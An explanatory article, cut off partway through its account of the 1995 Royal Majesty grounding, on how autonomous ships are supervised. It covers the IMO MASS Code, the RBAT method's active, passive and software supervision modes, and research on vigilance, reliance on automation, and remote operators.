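# Active, Passive and Software Supervision of Autonomous Ships

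## Autonomous ships and why they need supervision

An autonomous ship is a vessel on which software does part of the work that a crew would otherwise do, such as keeping a lookout, choosing a course or setting the speed. Regulators call these vessels maritime autonomous surface ships, or MASS. In practice, a person or another program is nearly always responsible for noticing when the software goes wrong. The supervisor can be a person who watches the whole time (active supervision), a person who stands by for alarms (passive supervision), or a second program that monitors the first and steps in by fixed rules (software supervision).

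### What the software does, and who is ashore

In May 2026, the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency that writes safety rules for international shipping, adopted the MASS Code for autonomous ships. The code, annexed to IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on its 111th Session* (2026), splits navigation into four sub-functions: planning the voyage, keeping track of the surroundings, avoiding collisions and groundings, and following the route while checking progress. A ship may automate any or all of them.

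Autonomous ships depend on sensing. *The Risk-Based Assessment Tool (RBAT) method description* (Kvinnesland, Hoem and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a system that combines radar, lidar, infrared and ordinary cameras, satellite positioning, electronic charts, an echo sounder, a microphone and the identification signals that other ships broadcast. A separate navigation system uses the resulting picture to choose a path and issues manoeuvring commands, which a propulsion control system turns into thrust.

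The Code treats each of a ship's functions separately, so whether a ship is autonomous rarely has a single answer. A ship might steer itself along the coast and then have a person steer it to the quay. It might also carry a crew who handle the cargo and engines while software navigates.

The operator who steers or monitors the ship from elsewhere sits in a remote operation centre (ROC), usually ashore. A data link carries sensor readings and camera images to the centre and commands back to the ship, so the operator's understanding of the situation is limited by the quality of the link. Under the Code, the ship must therefore be able to survive a weakened or lost link without help.

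Few ships yet operate with nobody on board, according to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026), although a growing number have completed trials successfully. The Code still requires these ships to have a human master, the legal captain, who is responsible for the ship at all times and may work from an ROC. If any crew or passengers are on board, the master must be too.

The idea of supervising a machine that controls itself is older than autonomous ships. In the 1960s, Thomas Sheridan and William Ferrell of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology studied how a person could operate a mechanical arm so far away that each signal took seconds to arrive. An operator who steers such an arm directly has to move it, wait to see what happened, and move it again. Sheridan and Ferrell proposed letting the distant machine close its own control loop. The machine measures its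 state, compares it with a target and corrects the difference without waiting for the operator, who sets the targets and monitors the results. Sheridan called this supervisory control, and in later work he gave the human supervisor five jobs: planning, instructing the computer, monitoring it, intervening, and learning from what happened.

An ordinary ship's autopilot already fits the description, since an officer sets a heading and the autopilot holds it. Machines now control more of the voyage. The meaning of "supervision" has also narrowed. In RBAT, it covers only monitoring and intervening. Either a person or a program can do this, whereas Sheridan's original account had a human supervising a machine.

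### A small cargo ship enters port

Kvinnesland and colleagues work through a port arrival, and a version of it is the running example here. A small cargo ship with nobody on the bridge has to slow down as it approaches its berth. The method breaks the voyage into phases, operations, functions and finally control actions. The relevant control action here is "adjust speed".

The *performing agent* is the person or program that carries out a control action. For speed control, it is the ship's propulsion and motion control system, which drives the thrusters on commands from the navigation system and needs a working power plant. Each control action has only one performing agent in normal operation. If two seem to share the work, analysts divide the action further until they can tell who does what, or name the one that makes the decision as the performing agent.

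The *supervisor* is a different person or program explicitly responsible for detecting trouble and deciding whether to intervene. On this ship it could be an operator in the ROC who follows the approach on a screen, or a separate program that compares speed with distance to the quay. Kvinnesland and colleagues require the supervisor to be independent of the performing agent. Built-in fault handling, such as the propulsion system detecting a dead component and switching to its spare, therefore does not make the system its own supervisor.

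Both assume an *operational envelope*, the pre-defined conditions within which the ship can safely carry out its normal operations. Under the Code, the envelope includes the area of operation, data link coverage, weather and traffic. One example in the Code is a cap on the number of other ships within six nautical miles. A ship may also need restrictions on its behaviour to stay inside the envelope, such as the 5-knot harbour speed limit in the RBAT example.

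If the ship fails to slow down, it is in an *unsafe condition*, meaning that it is outside its envelope and an accident can follow if nothing intervenes. The cause may be a broken part. It may also be a design flaw, in which case the ship is going too fast even though every component is working as designed. In the worst outcome in this example, the ship hits the dock at transit speed, causing one serious injury or several lesser ones. The 5-knot limit offers little protection because the function that should slow the ship to 5 knots has failed.

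A supervisor is useful only to the extent that it can use the time between the failure and the ship reaching the dock. A ship still moving at 10 knots covers about 300 metres a minute.

The supervisor can put the ship into a *fallback state*, which is designed to keep it as safe as possible once it has left its envelope. Holding position off the quay is one option, but it requires thrusters that respond to commands. If they don't, the ship needs another fallback, perhaps an anchor that software or a remote operator can release. Under the Code, a ship in normal operation should always have at least two independent fallback states available where the assessed risk warrants it.

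It also distinguishes these states from less serious problems. A ship that loses one sensor but can still operate within its envelope is in a degraded state and need not stop. In the most serious cases, when even the planned fallback fails, the contingency plans apply.

*Situation awareness*, finally, is what the supervisor needs to choose well. The psychologist Mica Endsley gave the standard definition in 1995 as perceiving what is going on, understanding what it means and projecting what will happen next. For the operator in the ROC, that means seeing that the ship is making 10 knots, knowing that it should be down to 5 by now, and realising that it will reach the dock in two minutes. An operator who has followed the whole approach may already know most of this, but one who has just been called to the screen by an alarm has to work it out from nothing while the ship keeps moving. Engineers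 use the same phrase for software that assembles a picture from sensors, so it is worth checking whether a document means the operator's awareness or the software's.

### Where the three modes come from

The division into active, passive and software supervision comes from the Risk-Based Assessment Tool (RBAT). The European Maritime Safety Agency (EMSA), a European Union body, commissioned RBAT from DNV in 2020. DNV is a classification society, a company that sets technical standards for ships and checks that ships meet them.

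There were no rules specific to autonomous ships, so a designer had to persuade the flag state, the country that registers the ship, that an unconventional design was safe enough. EMSA worried that each flag state would interpret this test differently and that safety levels would vary, so it wanted a common method that national administrations in the EU could use on preliminary designs. DNV's study ran from August 2020 to December 2024 and produced five reports. The method description then went through several more revisions, partly to match the finished software tool, and reached revision 4.2 on 24 April 2025.

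RBAT is a 19-step method for assessing whether a new use of automation or remote control is at least as safe as conventional shipping. It does not estimate how often the automation will fail, because its developers hold that nobody can put a credible probability on a design flaw in software. Much of the assessment therefore depends on what can stop a failure from becoming an accident, and so on who or what is supervising.

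### The MASS Code

The Code took effect on 1 July 2026. It is not mandatory, and nearly all its provisions are worded with "should". It covers cargo ships to which chapter I of SOLAS, the main treaty on safety at sea, applies. IMarEST's *MASS Code*, an article from a professional institute for marine engineers, describes these in practice as cargo ships above 500 gross tonnage on international voyages. The Code excludes warships, high-speed cargo craft and government ships on non-commercial service. It might also exclude the small cargo ship in the example, although IMO invites governments to apply the Code to smaller vessels as far as practicable.

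A mandatory Code is still years away. IMO first plans a phase to gather experience with the voluntary Code, and its Maritime Safety Committee is due to draw up the framework for that phase in December 2026, after running out of time in May. IMO expects to start drafting the mandatory Code in 2028, adopt it by 1 July 2030 and bring it into force on 1 January 2032. Several delegations called these dates unrealistic and suggested 2036, according to the main volume of IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on its 111th Session*. The working group conceded that 2032 was ambitious but kept the target, leaving room to revisit it.

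The Code defines an agent as a human or software responsible for "performing or supervising control actions", which is almost word for word RBAT's definition. A footnote lists RBAT among the risk assessment methods that designers may use. For each automated function and each phase of the voyage, the ship's records should show who or what performs the function, who or what supervises it, and where they are. The supervisor may be human, software or both. For example, either an independent function or a human operator may continuously supervise the system that monitors the ship's stability.

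The Code does not distinguish between a person who watches and a person who waits for an alarm. Under the Code, operators should "always be able and prepared to take over", with ample time and enough information to understand the situation before they do. On a plain reading, this permits passive supervision if the alarm comes early enough, but leaves designers and flag states to debate how early that is. Where people can take over navigation, the override should be simple, immediate and independent of the system it overrides.

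Remote operators should hold qualifications no lower than those in the 1978 STCW Convention, the treaty on seafarers' training and watchkeeping, and should have extra training in remote operation. IMO has yet to write the detailed requirements, but has agreed to produce guidance on training during the experience phase and mandatory standards later. The Code lets flag states treat an ROC as an extension of the ship's bridge, though one delegation objected that not enough is known yet about how ROCs perform. The Code sets no maximum number of ships per operator, but it states that adding a second ship to an ROC approved for one may mean reviewing the assumptions behind the approval.

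The provisions on alerts bear most directly on passive supervision. Where practicable, one situation should produce one alert, with enough information for the operator to understand the consequences and decide what to do. The system should keep the number of alerts down, especially those of high priority. The events that call for an alert include:

- entering a fallback state, or recognising the need to;
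- failing to reach a fallback state after leaving the operational envelope;
- losing a backup system;
- a critical system reaching, or being about to reach, the limits of the conditions its designers intended it for;
- a failure in the ROC itself.

If one workstation shows alerts from several ships, it should sort them by ship, and the operator should be able to pass a ship's alerts to a colleague. The master should receive alerts at all times.

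A ship that leaves its envelope should enter a predefined fallback state and alert the crew and remote operators. Designers should set testable conditions in advance for entering and leaving that state. The response should avoid harm to people, other ships, infrastructure and the sea. If the ship loses its link after a security incident, it should stay in fallback until somebody restores secure communication and control.

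Liam Talbot, who co-chairs IMarEST's group on autonomous ships, suggests in the institute's *From MASS Code to Maritime Practice* that this may be the most complex part of the Code. Somebody has to decide which measurements mark the boundary, how the ship will detect that it is approaching it, and what evidence would show that the fallback is safe. Talbot thinks these questions are difficult for a coastal survey vessel and considerably harder for a harbour tug among crewed traffic. The cargo ship coming in to its berth is more like the tug. If its software miscalculates where the boundary lies, it may neither enter fallback nor raise an alarm, and an operator relying on the alarm would have no reason to check the ship.

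## The three modes defined and told apart

The mode of supervision determines whether that operator should have been checking the ship anyway. Kvinnesland and colleagues define the three modes in the RBAT method description, along with a fourth category for control actions that nobody supervises.

### RBAT's four categories

In *active supervision*, a person is responsible for continuously monitoring an automated control action so that they can intervene at any stage, using their own judgement about how best to act. A footnote defines "continuously" as paying attention to the function for as long as it runs. On the small cargo ship, the ROC operator would monitor the speed from the first command to slow down until the ship is alongside.

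In *passive supervision*, a person is responsible for being available and for intervening when the system signals for help, usually through an alarm triggered by pre-defined parameters. A footnote defines "available" only as being close enough to intervene on demand. It sets no response time and does not require the operator to be at the screen or even awake. Designers have to decide those points based on how long the ship can safely go without intervention.

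In *software supervision*, a program continuously monitors the control action and intervenes without involving a person. It might intervene when a measurement passes a preset limit or when components that should agree produce different results.

*No supervision* means no person or program has the job of monitoring the control action. The agent performing the action may still have built-in fault handling, so an unsupervised function can have some protection.

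| Category | Who has to notice the trouble | Who decides whether to intervene | When attention is due |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Active supervision | The person, with or without an alarm | The person | The whole time the function runs |
| Passive supervision | The system, which raises an alarm | The person | From the alarm onwards |
| Software supervision | The program | The program | The whole time the function runs |
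| No supervision | Nobody | Nobody | Never |

The supervisor is whoever decides whether to intervene. Who detects problems is a less reliable way to identify the supervisor, because human supervisors often depend on a system to monitor the function and detect problems for them. An active supervisor can use alarms but should also catch problems that trigger none, by comparing camera images, radar and the chart, much as an officer on a ship's bridge would. A passive supervisor has no duty to do this. A *silent failure*, one that produces no alarm or gives misleading or late information, can therefore go unnoticed under passive supervision until something else draws the operator's attention to it.

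The rule that the supervisor must be independent of the performing agent sounds simple, but it causes trouble in several of the cases below.

### Why software has its own category

RBAT's developers arrived at these definitions in stages. The first volume of EMSA's *Framework for Generic Risk Assessment Tool for MASS Concepts* (2020) sorted people and machines by whether they perform a function, support it or supervise it. The second volume (2020) divided supervision into active, passive and none, and let any agent, human or machine, be an active or passive supervisor.

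Machine supervision did not fit the definition of either active or passive supervision. A program monitors a function all the time, like an active supervisor, but responds only when something crosses a pre-defined limit, like a passive one. The second volume ended by describing machine supervision as a mix of the two and suggesting that it might need a separate definition.

EMSA's *Specific MASS Concepts & Risk Evaluation Technique Proposed for Testing the RBAT* (2021) introduced "machine supervision", which later became "software supervision", and reserved the active and passive modes for people. It also added the reference to human judgement in the definition of active supervision, and the footnote on what "available" means.

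The rule for identifying the supervisor also changed. In 2020, the supervisor was the agent that both made the decision and performed the intervention, but from 2021 it was the agent that made the decision, whoever carried it out. The later rule suits ships better, since an operator who decides to stop will normally order the ship to hold position and leave software to control the thrusters.

A larger change is in what analysts attach the mode to. In the 2020 and 2021 versions, they named a supervisor for each control action near the start of the assessment, before looking at what could go wrong. EMSA's 2021 report already recognised that analysts cannot always name the supervisor until they know what has failed. For example, a person on board might actively supervise an operation, but if one of the systems involved fails, the alarm might go to a control-room operator who supervises that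 system passively.

Analysts now record the mode for each *mitigation measure*, an action independent of the failed agent that stops an unsafe condition from becoming an accident. An example is "The operator sees on camera that the ship is too fast and stops it."

### A mode is an assigned duty

All four categories describe responsibilities. Kvinnesland and colleagues insist that if an operator is responsible for active supervision, job descriptions, procedures and routines must reflect it. Designers should provisionally choose a mode before the hazard analysis begins and set it out in the *concept of operations*, the document that describes how the owner intends to run the ship. The choice should take into account the size of the fleet, the number and skills of the staff, and the displays they will use.

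The mode therefore depends on what an operator is assigned to do, not on what they are doing at a given moment. An operator who is assigned to watch the cargo ship's approach but spends five minutes reading email is still an active supervisor, though they are doing the job badly. An operator on standby who happens to watch the whole approach is still a passive supervisor. Their watching may well prevent an accident, but an analyst cannot count on it, because the next operator is not required to watch.

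This makes the categories more useful for design, where people have to decide who is responsible for what, than for explaining an accident. An investigator who learns that a ship was under active supervision still has to find out whether anyone was watching.

### Borderline cases

**Software raises the alarm and a person decides.** Suppose a separate program detects that the cargo ship is still making 10 knots and alerts the ROC, where the operator decides to stop it. Either the program or the operator could be called the supervisor. Kvinnesland and colleagues class this as passive supervision because the program handles detection and the operator only has to be available to respond.

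One operator at one desk can be responsible for both active and passive supervision. In one worked example, a ship has no valid voyage plan and may run aground. The operator might notice the danger on the cameras, radar or electronic chart without an alarm, and then make the ship hold position or steer clear. This requires active supervision. The operator might also respond to a grounding alarm from the chart system, which requires only passive supervision.

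RBAT also classifies the operator's response by the source of the alarm. If the propulsion system reports its own fault and the operator takes over, RBAT treats the response as part of that system's built-in fault handling. The response counts as an independent mitigation measure only if the alarm comes from something that could have detected the problem without relying on the propulsion system, though the two alarms might look identical on the operator's screen.

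**The alarm has a time limit.** In the grounding example, the navigation system holds the ship's position by itself if the operator does not react to the alarm within a set time. The example presents this as a single measure and does not label its mode, although each measure is supposed to have exactly one. Going by who decides, the measure combines two modes. Supervision is passive until the time runs out and software supervision afterwards, because at that point no person needs to take part in the decision. (An operator who is happy with the default could also let the timer run out on purpose, and it would be hard to tell this from the log.)

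Recording the operator's response and the automatic stop as separate measures would be clearer. An analyst still could not treat them as fully independent, because both depend on the same alarm. The automatic stop counts as supervision only when the navigation system is not the agent that failed. In the example, the faulty plan comes from a separate voyage planning system, and the analysis assumes that errors cannot spread between the two systems.

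EMSA's second 2020 volume suggests that if an operator who is supposed to supervise ship A actively is also performing control actions on ship B, supervision of ship A will likely become passive. If something then goes wrong on ship A, the operator will lack the situation awareness that continuous watching would have provided.

The operator is still assigned to supervise Ship A actively but cannot do so. What remains may not even count as passive supervision, which needs an alarm for the failure in question, because a designer who was counting on a continuous watch may not have provided one. Ship A would then have no effective supervision against that failure until the operator looked back at it. The remedy is to change the plan, for example by adding an operator or the missing alarm, and not just to relabel the mode.

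A program's checks on itself are only built-in fault handling, but where one program ends and another begins depends on how finely the analyst divides the function. If the analyst treats manoeuvring as a single function, all the checks inside it are self-checks. If the analyst divides it into smaller functions that run on physically separate controllers, Kvinnesland and colleagues accept that some of those controllers may be able to supervise each other, although they may still share weaknesses.

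On the cargo ship, the navigation system could supervise the propulsion system by comparing the ship's actual motion with its expected motion. It could not independently supervise its own choice of path. It might also detect a problem without being able to identify it. If it then had to call on an operator to decide what to do, the supervision would be passive, even though software had detected the problem.

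An operator who steers the ship remotely becomes the performing agent, so remote control is not a mode of supervision. Another person or a program can then supervise the operator. EMSA's 2021 report called for the machine category to cover the supervision of people as well as of other machines, and the current definition of software supervision still allows this.

A colleague who watches the person steering is harder to classify. The current definitions of active and passive supervision refer to the "automated performance" of a control action, so on a strict reading they do not apply when a person is at the controls. The 2021 definitions omitted the word "automated" and would have covered the colleague.

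RBAT does not let software that is performing a control action take part in the mitigation measures for its own failure, but it does let a person do so. If the operator steers towards shallow water and the chart system sounds an alarm, the operator's own correction can count as part of the mitigation. This fits awkwardly with the rule that the supervisor must be a different agent, because the alarm detects the mistake independently but the operator who made it still decides how to respond.

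### One ship, several modes

The same piece of automation can need different supervision in different conditions. Rødseth and Wennersberg (2023), in *A Criticism of Proposed Levels of Autonomy for MASS*, illustrate this with an ordinary ship's autopilot:

- Among obstacles, an operator has to keep assessing whether it is still safe to leave the autopilot on, and take control if it is not.
- With an anti-collision radar that warns the operator early enough, the operator can trust the autopilot until the warning comes.
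- If the operator knows that there is nothing to hit for some time ahead, the autopilot can be left alone for that time.

The autopilot does the same thing in all three situations, but in RBAT's terms the operator's supervision is active among the obstacles, passive with the radar and arguably absent on the empty sea.

Modes can change with the phase of the voyage. Kvinnesland and colleagues describe a pair of ships that need active supervision when entering and leaving port, and passive supervision during the rest of the voyage. The cargo ship's operator might likewise stand by for alarms at sea and start watching continuously at the harbour entrance.

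The modes can also differ between functions at the same moment. Rødseth and Wennersberg point out that fire protection may have to work without human attention for the whole voyage, while navigation can do so only where the anti-collision system can detect problems early enough for an operator to help. People in different control centres might be responsible for different functions of one ship.

Two failures of the same function may need different supervisors. A program that checks the commands reaching the thrusters can easily detect when they stop arriving or fall outside the permitted range. It may miss a command that arrives on time and looks reasonable but is wrong for the situation. An operator watching the ship's movement might catch the error.

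A statement such as "this ship is under passive supervision" is therefore incomplete unless it also specifies the function, the phase of the voyage and the failure that the supervisor is supposed to handle.

### How other classifications compare

Many discussions of automation describe a human as in, on or out of the loop. In common usage, a person *in the loop* has to act or give approval before the machine proceeds. A person *on the loop* lets it proceed but can override it, and a person *out of the loop* has no part in the decision. Active and passive supervisors are both on the loop, so that term does not distinguish an operator who is watching from one who is waiting in the next room. The three terms also do not cover a program that supervises another program.

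Nor is the usage consistent. DNV's 2018 guideline on autonomous ships, which EMSA's first 2020 volume reviews, sets out five levels for each function:

- manual operation;
- decision support;
- decision support in which the system can act once a person approves;
- self-controlled, in which the system acts and a person can override it;
- autonomous, in which a person normally cannot intervene in the function.

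The guideline, which DNV has since revised, links the phrase "human in the loop" both to functions that need approval and to self-controlled ones. Active and passive supervision would both fall under "self-controlled". At the autonomous level, a supervisor that could intervene in the function would normally have to be software.

IMO's four degrees of autonomy describe whole ships. The first is a ship with automated processes and decision support, the second a remotely controlled ship with seafarers on board, the third a remotely controlled ship without them, and the fourth a fully autonomous ship. The degrees depend largely on where the crew are. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares, 2025) reports that people support control and monitoring even at the fourth degree, usually from the shore. The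 degree does not specify whether they are watching continuously or standing by.

The 2019 guidance from Bureau Veritas, a French classification society, is closer to RBAT. It has one scale for how much decision-making people hand over to the system and another for human control. The second scale distinguishes people who actively monitor from those who are available to respond to alarms. EMSA's first volume also reviewed this guidance, so the guidance may be one source of RBAT's distinction.

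The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) lists operator control modes, which describe how the operator is involved in controlling the ship. Rødseth and Wennersberg give these as monitoring, strategic control, tactical control and direct control. Monitoring can happen whether the operator or the automation is in control, so it does not correspond to either of RBAT's human modes.

Rødseth and Wennersberg's own scheme is a better match because it distinguishes modes by when the operator has to pay attention. In "operator exclusive" mode, the operator is in control, perhaps with some help from automation, and must be able to intervene immediately. In "operator assisted" mode, the automation can control the ship but needs continuous attention. In "constrained autonomous" mode, the automation is in control within set limits and must alert the operator early enough for a safe takeover.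 The European research project Seamless likewise separates automatic operations under continuous supervision, such as automatic docking, from constrained autonomy without continuous supervision.

Operator-assisted mode resembles active supervision, and constrained autonomy resembles passive supervision, but there are differences. Rødseth and Wennersberg let the operator in assisted mode leave the controls for short periods at their own discretion, whereas active supervision in RBAT requires attention for as long as the function runs. They also treat the operator in that mode as being in control, while in RBAT the software is still the performing agent. Because they divide control between the operator and the automation, they have no separate mode for software supervision.

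Zhang and colleagues describe two kinds of remote supervisor. A "backup" operator evaluates incoming navigational information and decides whether to take over. A "passive-control" operator remains on standby until the system explicitly asks for help. The passive-control operator is clearly a passive supervisor in RBAT's sense. The backup operator is closer to an active supervisor, although the name suggests standby. This second match is less exact because the description is based on who decides to take over and does not mention continuous attention.

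The word "supervision" can itself be confusing. Zhang and colleagues define an autonomous ship as one that uses AI to operate "without human supervision", but they also describe at length the people who supervise it. This makes sense only if "supervision" in the definition means something like constant oversight.

"Passive monitoring" is even easier to misread. In research on human performance, it often means watching a machine continuously without controlling it. In a 2001 experiment with air traffic controllers, for example, Ulla Metzger and Raja Parasuraman compared "active control" with "passive monitoring", in which the controllers watched the traffic but did not direct it. In RBAT, a person who must watch like this and can intervene is an active supervisor. Results on passive monitoring are therefore often evidence about active supervision, and may reveal little about an operator who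 is doing something else when the alarm sounds.

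## Active supervision: a person watches continuously

On the small cargo ship, active supervision means that an ROC operator monitors the whole approach using the camera picture, radar, electronic chart, and the ship's speed and heading.

### How the operator finds a fault

The operator starts by predicting what the screens should show a minute from now. The operator knows that the ship should be down to 5 knots at the harbour entrance, and roughly how quickly this ship loses speed, and so expects a lower speed, a shorter radar distance to the quay, and the breakwater further along in the camera picture.

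The operator then compares the screens with the prediction. If they match, the operator extends the prediction by another minute. If they don't, the fault could lie in the ship, in a sensor or in the operator's own expectation, and the operator finds out which by checking a source that does not share data with the suspect one. For example, speed and chart position may both come from the same satellite receiver and be wrong together. Radar measures the distance to the quay separately, so comparing it with the chart can reveal the error. Once satisfied that the problem is real, the operator orders the ship to hold position or takes control, whether or not an alarm has sounded.

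Suppose a position error makes the ship appear 200 metres further from its berth than it is. The navigation system slows the ship correctly for the calculated distance, and every component reports normal operation. An alarm that compares speed with distance does not sound, because it uses the same wrong distance. The chart shows 500 metres to go, but the radar shows 300. At 5 knots, the ship covers the 200-metre difference in about 80 seconds.

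This is a silent failure, in which the output is plausible but wrong. It is the best argument for having a person watch, because a person can notice that a picture looks odd without a list of the ways it might go wrong. A program could make the same comparison with the radar, but only if its designers had thought of it.

Continuous watching also saves time, because an operator who has followed the approach does not have to work out the situation from scratch before responding. RBAT's risk ratings give active supervision some credit for this.

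Both arguments assume that the operator is looking, and there are eighty years of research on whether people in this position keep looking.

### Attention over a long watch

During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force wanted to know how long an airborne radar operator could search for submarines before starting to miss them. The psychologist Norman Mackworth built a laboratory version of the task. A pointer moved round a blank clock face in small steps, one per second. Occasionally it jumped twice the usual distance, and the participant had to press a key. The pointer made 12 double jumps each half hour, at irregular intervals, during a two-hour session.

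In Mackworth's 1948 results, participants missed about 16% of the double jumps in the first half hour, 26% in the second, 27% in the third and 28% in the fourth. Most of this decline in detection, which psychologists call the *vigilance decrement*, happened within the first hour.

How far this applies to a ship is debatable. A double jump was over in a second, while a ship's excessive speed persists, so the operator has many chances to notice it. Participants watching the clock also had nothing to understand or predict. On the other hand, double jumps came 24 times an hour, and a serious navigation failure might come once in years of watches.

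That rarity matters because an observer who misses signals may have become either worse at telling them from the background or more reluctant to report them. Signal detection theory separates the two causes using the hit rate *H* (the share of real signals that the observer reports) and the false alarm rate *F* (the share of non-signals reported as signals). The ability to tell signals from the background, called sensitivity, is *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*), where *z* converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. Reluctance is *c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)].

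An observer might start with 84% hits and 16% false alarms and end with 69% hits and 7% false alarms. Sensitivity stays almost the same, at about 2.0, but reluctance rises from 0 to about 0.5. The observer can still see the signals but now wants stronger evidence before reporting one, which is reasonable when signals are rare.

Experiments have found both a loss of sensitivity and a growing reluctance to report signals. In 1979, Raja Parasuraman reported that sensitivity falls mainly when events come quickly and the observer must compare each one with a remembered standard. A ship's supervisor compares the screens with a remembered plan, but events come slowly during an approach, so reluctance may be the larger risk. Feedback and practice can correct reluctance, but a loss of sensitivity calls for rest or an easier display.

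Watching while nothing happens is also tiring. In a 2008 review, Joel Warm, Parasuraman and Gerald Matthews argued that vigilance tasks are hard mental work because the observer must keep making decisions with few events to help them stay alert. Participants rate these tasks as demanding and report more stress afterwards. Blood flow to the brain falls as they detect fewer signals, but it stays level in people who look at the same display without having to detect anything. Other researchers emphasize boredom and mind-wandering. On either account, an operator who has had nothing to do for three hours is unlikely to be fresh when something goes wrong.

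### Reliable automation and the ironies of automation

Mackworth's participants had no reason to think anyone else was watching the clock, but a ship's supervisor watches a machine that is nearly always right. This creates a separate problem, *overreliance*, in which the supervisor checks the machine less than its failures warrant.

Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh tested this in 1993 with a simplified flight simulation. Participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated system monitored the engine gauges, and they had to step in when it missed a fault. The group whose automation had constant reliability caught about a third of its failures, while the group whose automation alternated between high and low reliability caught about four fifths. When participants had only the gauges to monitor, they caught nearly all the failures.

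The last result is encouraging for active supervision because it suggests that people can monitor reliable automation well if it is their only task. It also shows how much worse they monitor when they are given something else to do. But the sessions were short, and failures were far more common than they would be at sea. In a study by Ulla Metzger and Parasuraman, air traffic controllers had no second task in that sense, yet in heavy traffic they were still worse at detecting conflicts when they watched than when they directed the aircraft themselves.

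The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying difficulty in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which is mainly about industrial plants. Designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, then leave a person to handle whatever they could not automate. That person gets less practice, so their skills fade, even though the situations left to them are the hardest. If the computer was installed because it decides faster or from more data than a person can, the person cannot fully check its decisions in real time.

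Bainbridge also drew on Mackworth's work to argue that even a motivated person cannot keep watching for much more than half an hour when little happens on the display. An automatic alarm could alert the person, but somebody would then have to notice when the alarm itself fails, which requires the same sustained attention. On ships, active supervision is therefore weakest where designers most want it, as a check on automation that fails rarely and in ways nobody has foreseen.

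### Evidence from remote operators

There is little direct evidence on remote ship operators. The best-known early trials were part of MUNIN, a European Union project on unmanned cargo ships. In *From desk to field*, Man, Lundh and colleagues (2015) put four master mariners and one ship's engineer through five scenarios over two days in a prototype shore control centre. After about two hours of preparation, the participants took turns as operator, captain and engineer.

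Each operator was responsible for six simulated ships. Each ship had a dashboard with nine panels for areas such as sailing and engines, and each panel showed a green, yellow or red flag. Yellow meant something needed attention, and red meant it needed immediate action. The scenarios included two engine faults, heavy weather, another ship that failed to give way, and a careful passage through a channel.

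The system sometimes raised no alarm when it should have. One operator, busy with several tasks, missed an alarm that was on the screen, and a participant said that without sound "we probably would miss it". Other alarms came too late for operators to think through a response. In the collision scenario, the operator thought he could manage alone and admitted to calling the captain late. The captain, who was supposed to make the final decision, then had to work out the situation from the beginning.

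In RBAT's terms this was closer to passive supervision, because flags showed the operators where to look and six ships were too many to follow closely. The missing alarms might have tested active supervision, but Man and colleagues did not score whether operators found those problems unaided. Some operators said they could feel a situation heading towards red, and active supervision depends on this kind of anticipation. The trials had five participants and used software that was still under development, so they are better for revealing problems than for measuring how common they are.

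The finding most directly relevant to active supervision is that remote operators lose what seafarers call *ship sense*. An officer on a bridge feels the ship roll and slam, hears the engines, and notices changes without effort. The MUNIN operators sat in a quiet office and had to get everything from screens. They asked for onboard cameras and sound to check what the instruments showed. Losing these cues also leaves operators with fewer independent ways to detect a faulty sensor.

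The screens that remote operators rely on can vary greatly. In *Analysis of Situation Awareness of Remote Ship Operator Using Simulator*, Kawashima, Itoh and colleagues tracked the eyes of three people at Japan's National Maritime Research Institute as they monitored a simulated 16.5-metre vessel on automatic navigation. Partway through, the screen showing the view ahead went blank, and the operator had to steer by hand until it came back. The system failed again later.

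During the first event, one participant spent 92% of the time looking at the view ahead and 3% looking at the chart. Another divided the time almost equally between the view, the chart and the display of the ship's speed and heading. All three participants looked at the chart more during the second event, having already lost the view once. The participant who mostly watched the view ahead was also the most experienced, with a ship officer's licence and hundreds of simulator sessions. Three participants are too few to show whether experience explains this habit, but someone who looks at the chart only 3% of the time has little opportunity to catch an error on it.

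The study adapted a standard technique for measuring situation awareness. In the original, the simulation freezes at random moments and participants answer questions that have right and wrong answers. Kawashima and colleagues paused the simulation at set points and asked what information participants needed and what they planned to do. The results therefore describe how these operators thought, but not how accurate their awareness was. The runs were also too short to reveal any decline in vigilance.

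There seem to be no measurements yet of how well operators detect silent failures over a full working watch in a real ROC, including night shifts. Recent work has mostly concerned other questions. Lynch's 2025 thesis, *Investigating decision-making in human-machine teams*, used interviews, error prediction and a study of a drone accident to work out how control centres could support operators' decisions. The 2024 experiment by Veitch and colleagues deals with workload as well as attention. For long watches, accidents on conventional ships are still some of the most useful evidence.

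### The Royal Majesty, 1995

At 22:25 on 10 June 1995, the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* ran onto a shoal about 10 miles east of Nantucket, Massachusetts, with 1,509 people on board. The ship was about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The US National Transportation Safety Board's official report on the accident is *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997).

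The ship was sailing from Bermuda to Boston, with an autopilot that followed a programmed track using positions from a GPS receiver. According to an NTSB (1997) letter on the accident, about 52 minutes after departure the receiver's antenna cable had separated enough to cut off the satellite signal. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates position from speed and heading without accounting for wind or current. For more than 30 hours, an east-northeasterly wind and sea pushed the ship off its track while the autopilot held the course it calculated to be right.

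The receiver did give warnings. It chirped for one second, and it showed "DR" and "SOL" on a coaster-sized display for the rest of the voyage. It could also trigger an external alarm, but nobody had connected one. It marked its position data as invalid, but the autopilot's program did not check for the mark. The autopilot's manufacturer knew that Loran-C, a radio navigation system, would back up the GPS, but nobody had told the company that the receiver would fall back on dead reckoning.

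The officers were therefore the remaining safeguard. They knew what the letters meant, but all testified that they had not seen them. They plotted the ship's position from the GPS every hour. The chief officer testified that he compared the GPS and Loran-C positions at 17:00 and 18:00 and found them about a mile apart, which is hard to reconcile with an error of at least 15 miles five hours later.

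More clues came during the evening:

- At about 18:45, the chief officer picked up a radar target where he expected the buoy at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes. Glare from the setting sun kept him from confirming it by eye, and he did not mention this to the master or to the officer who relieved him at 20:00.
- At about 20:30, lookouts reported a yellow light and then several high red lights. There are radio towers with red lights on Nantucket, and ships in the traffic lanes, about 30 miles away, do not normally see them. The second officer acknowledged the reports and did nothing further.
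- At 20:42, a fishing vessel radioed a cruise ship at a position well outside the lanes. The call conveyed no urgency, and the fishermen mentioned the wrong location only in Portuguese, among themselves.
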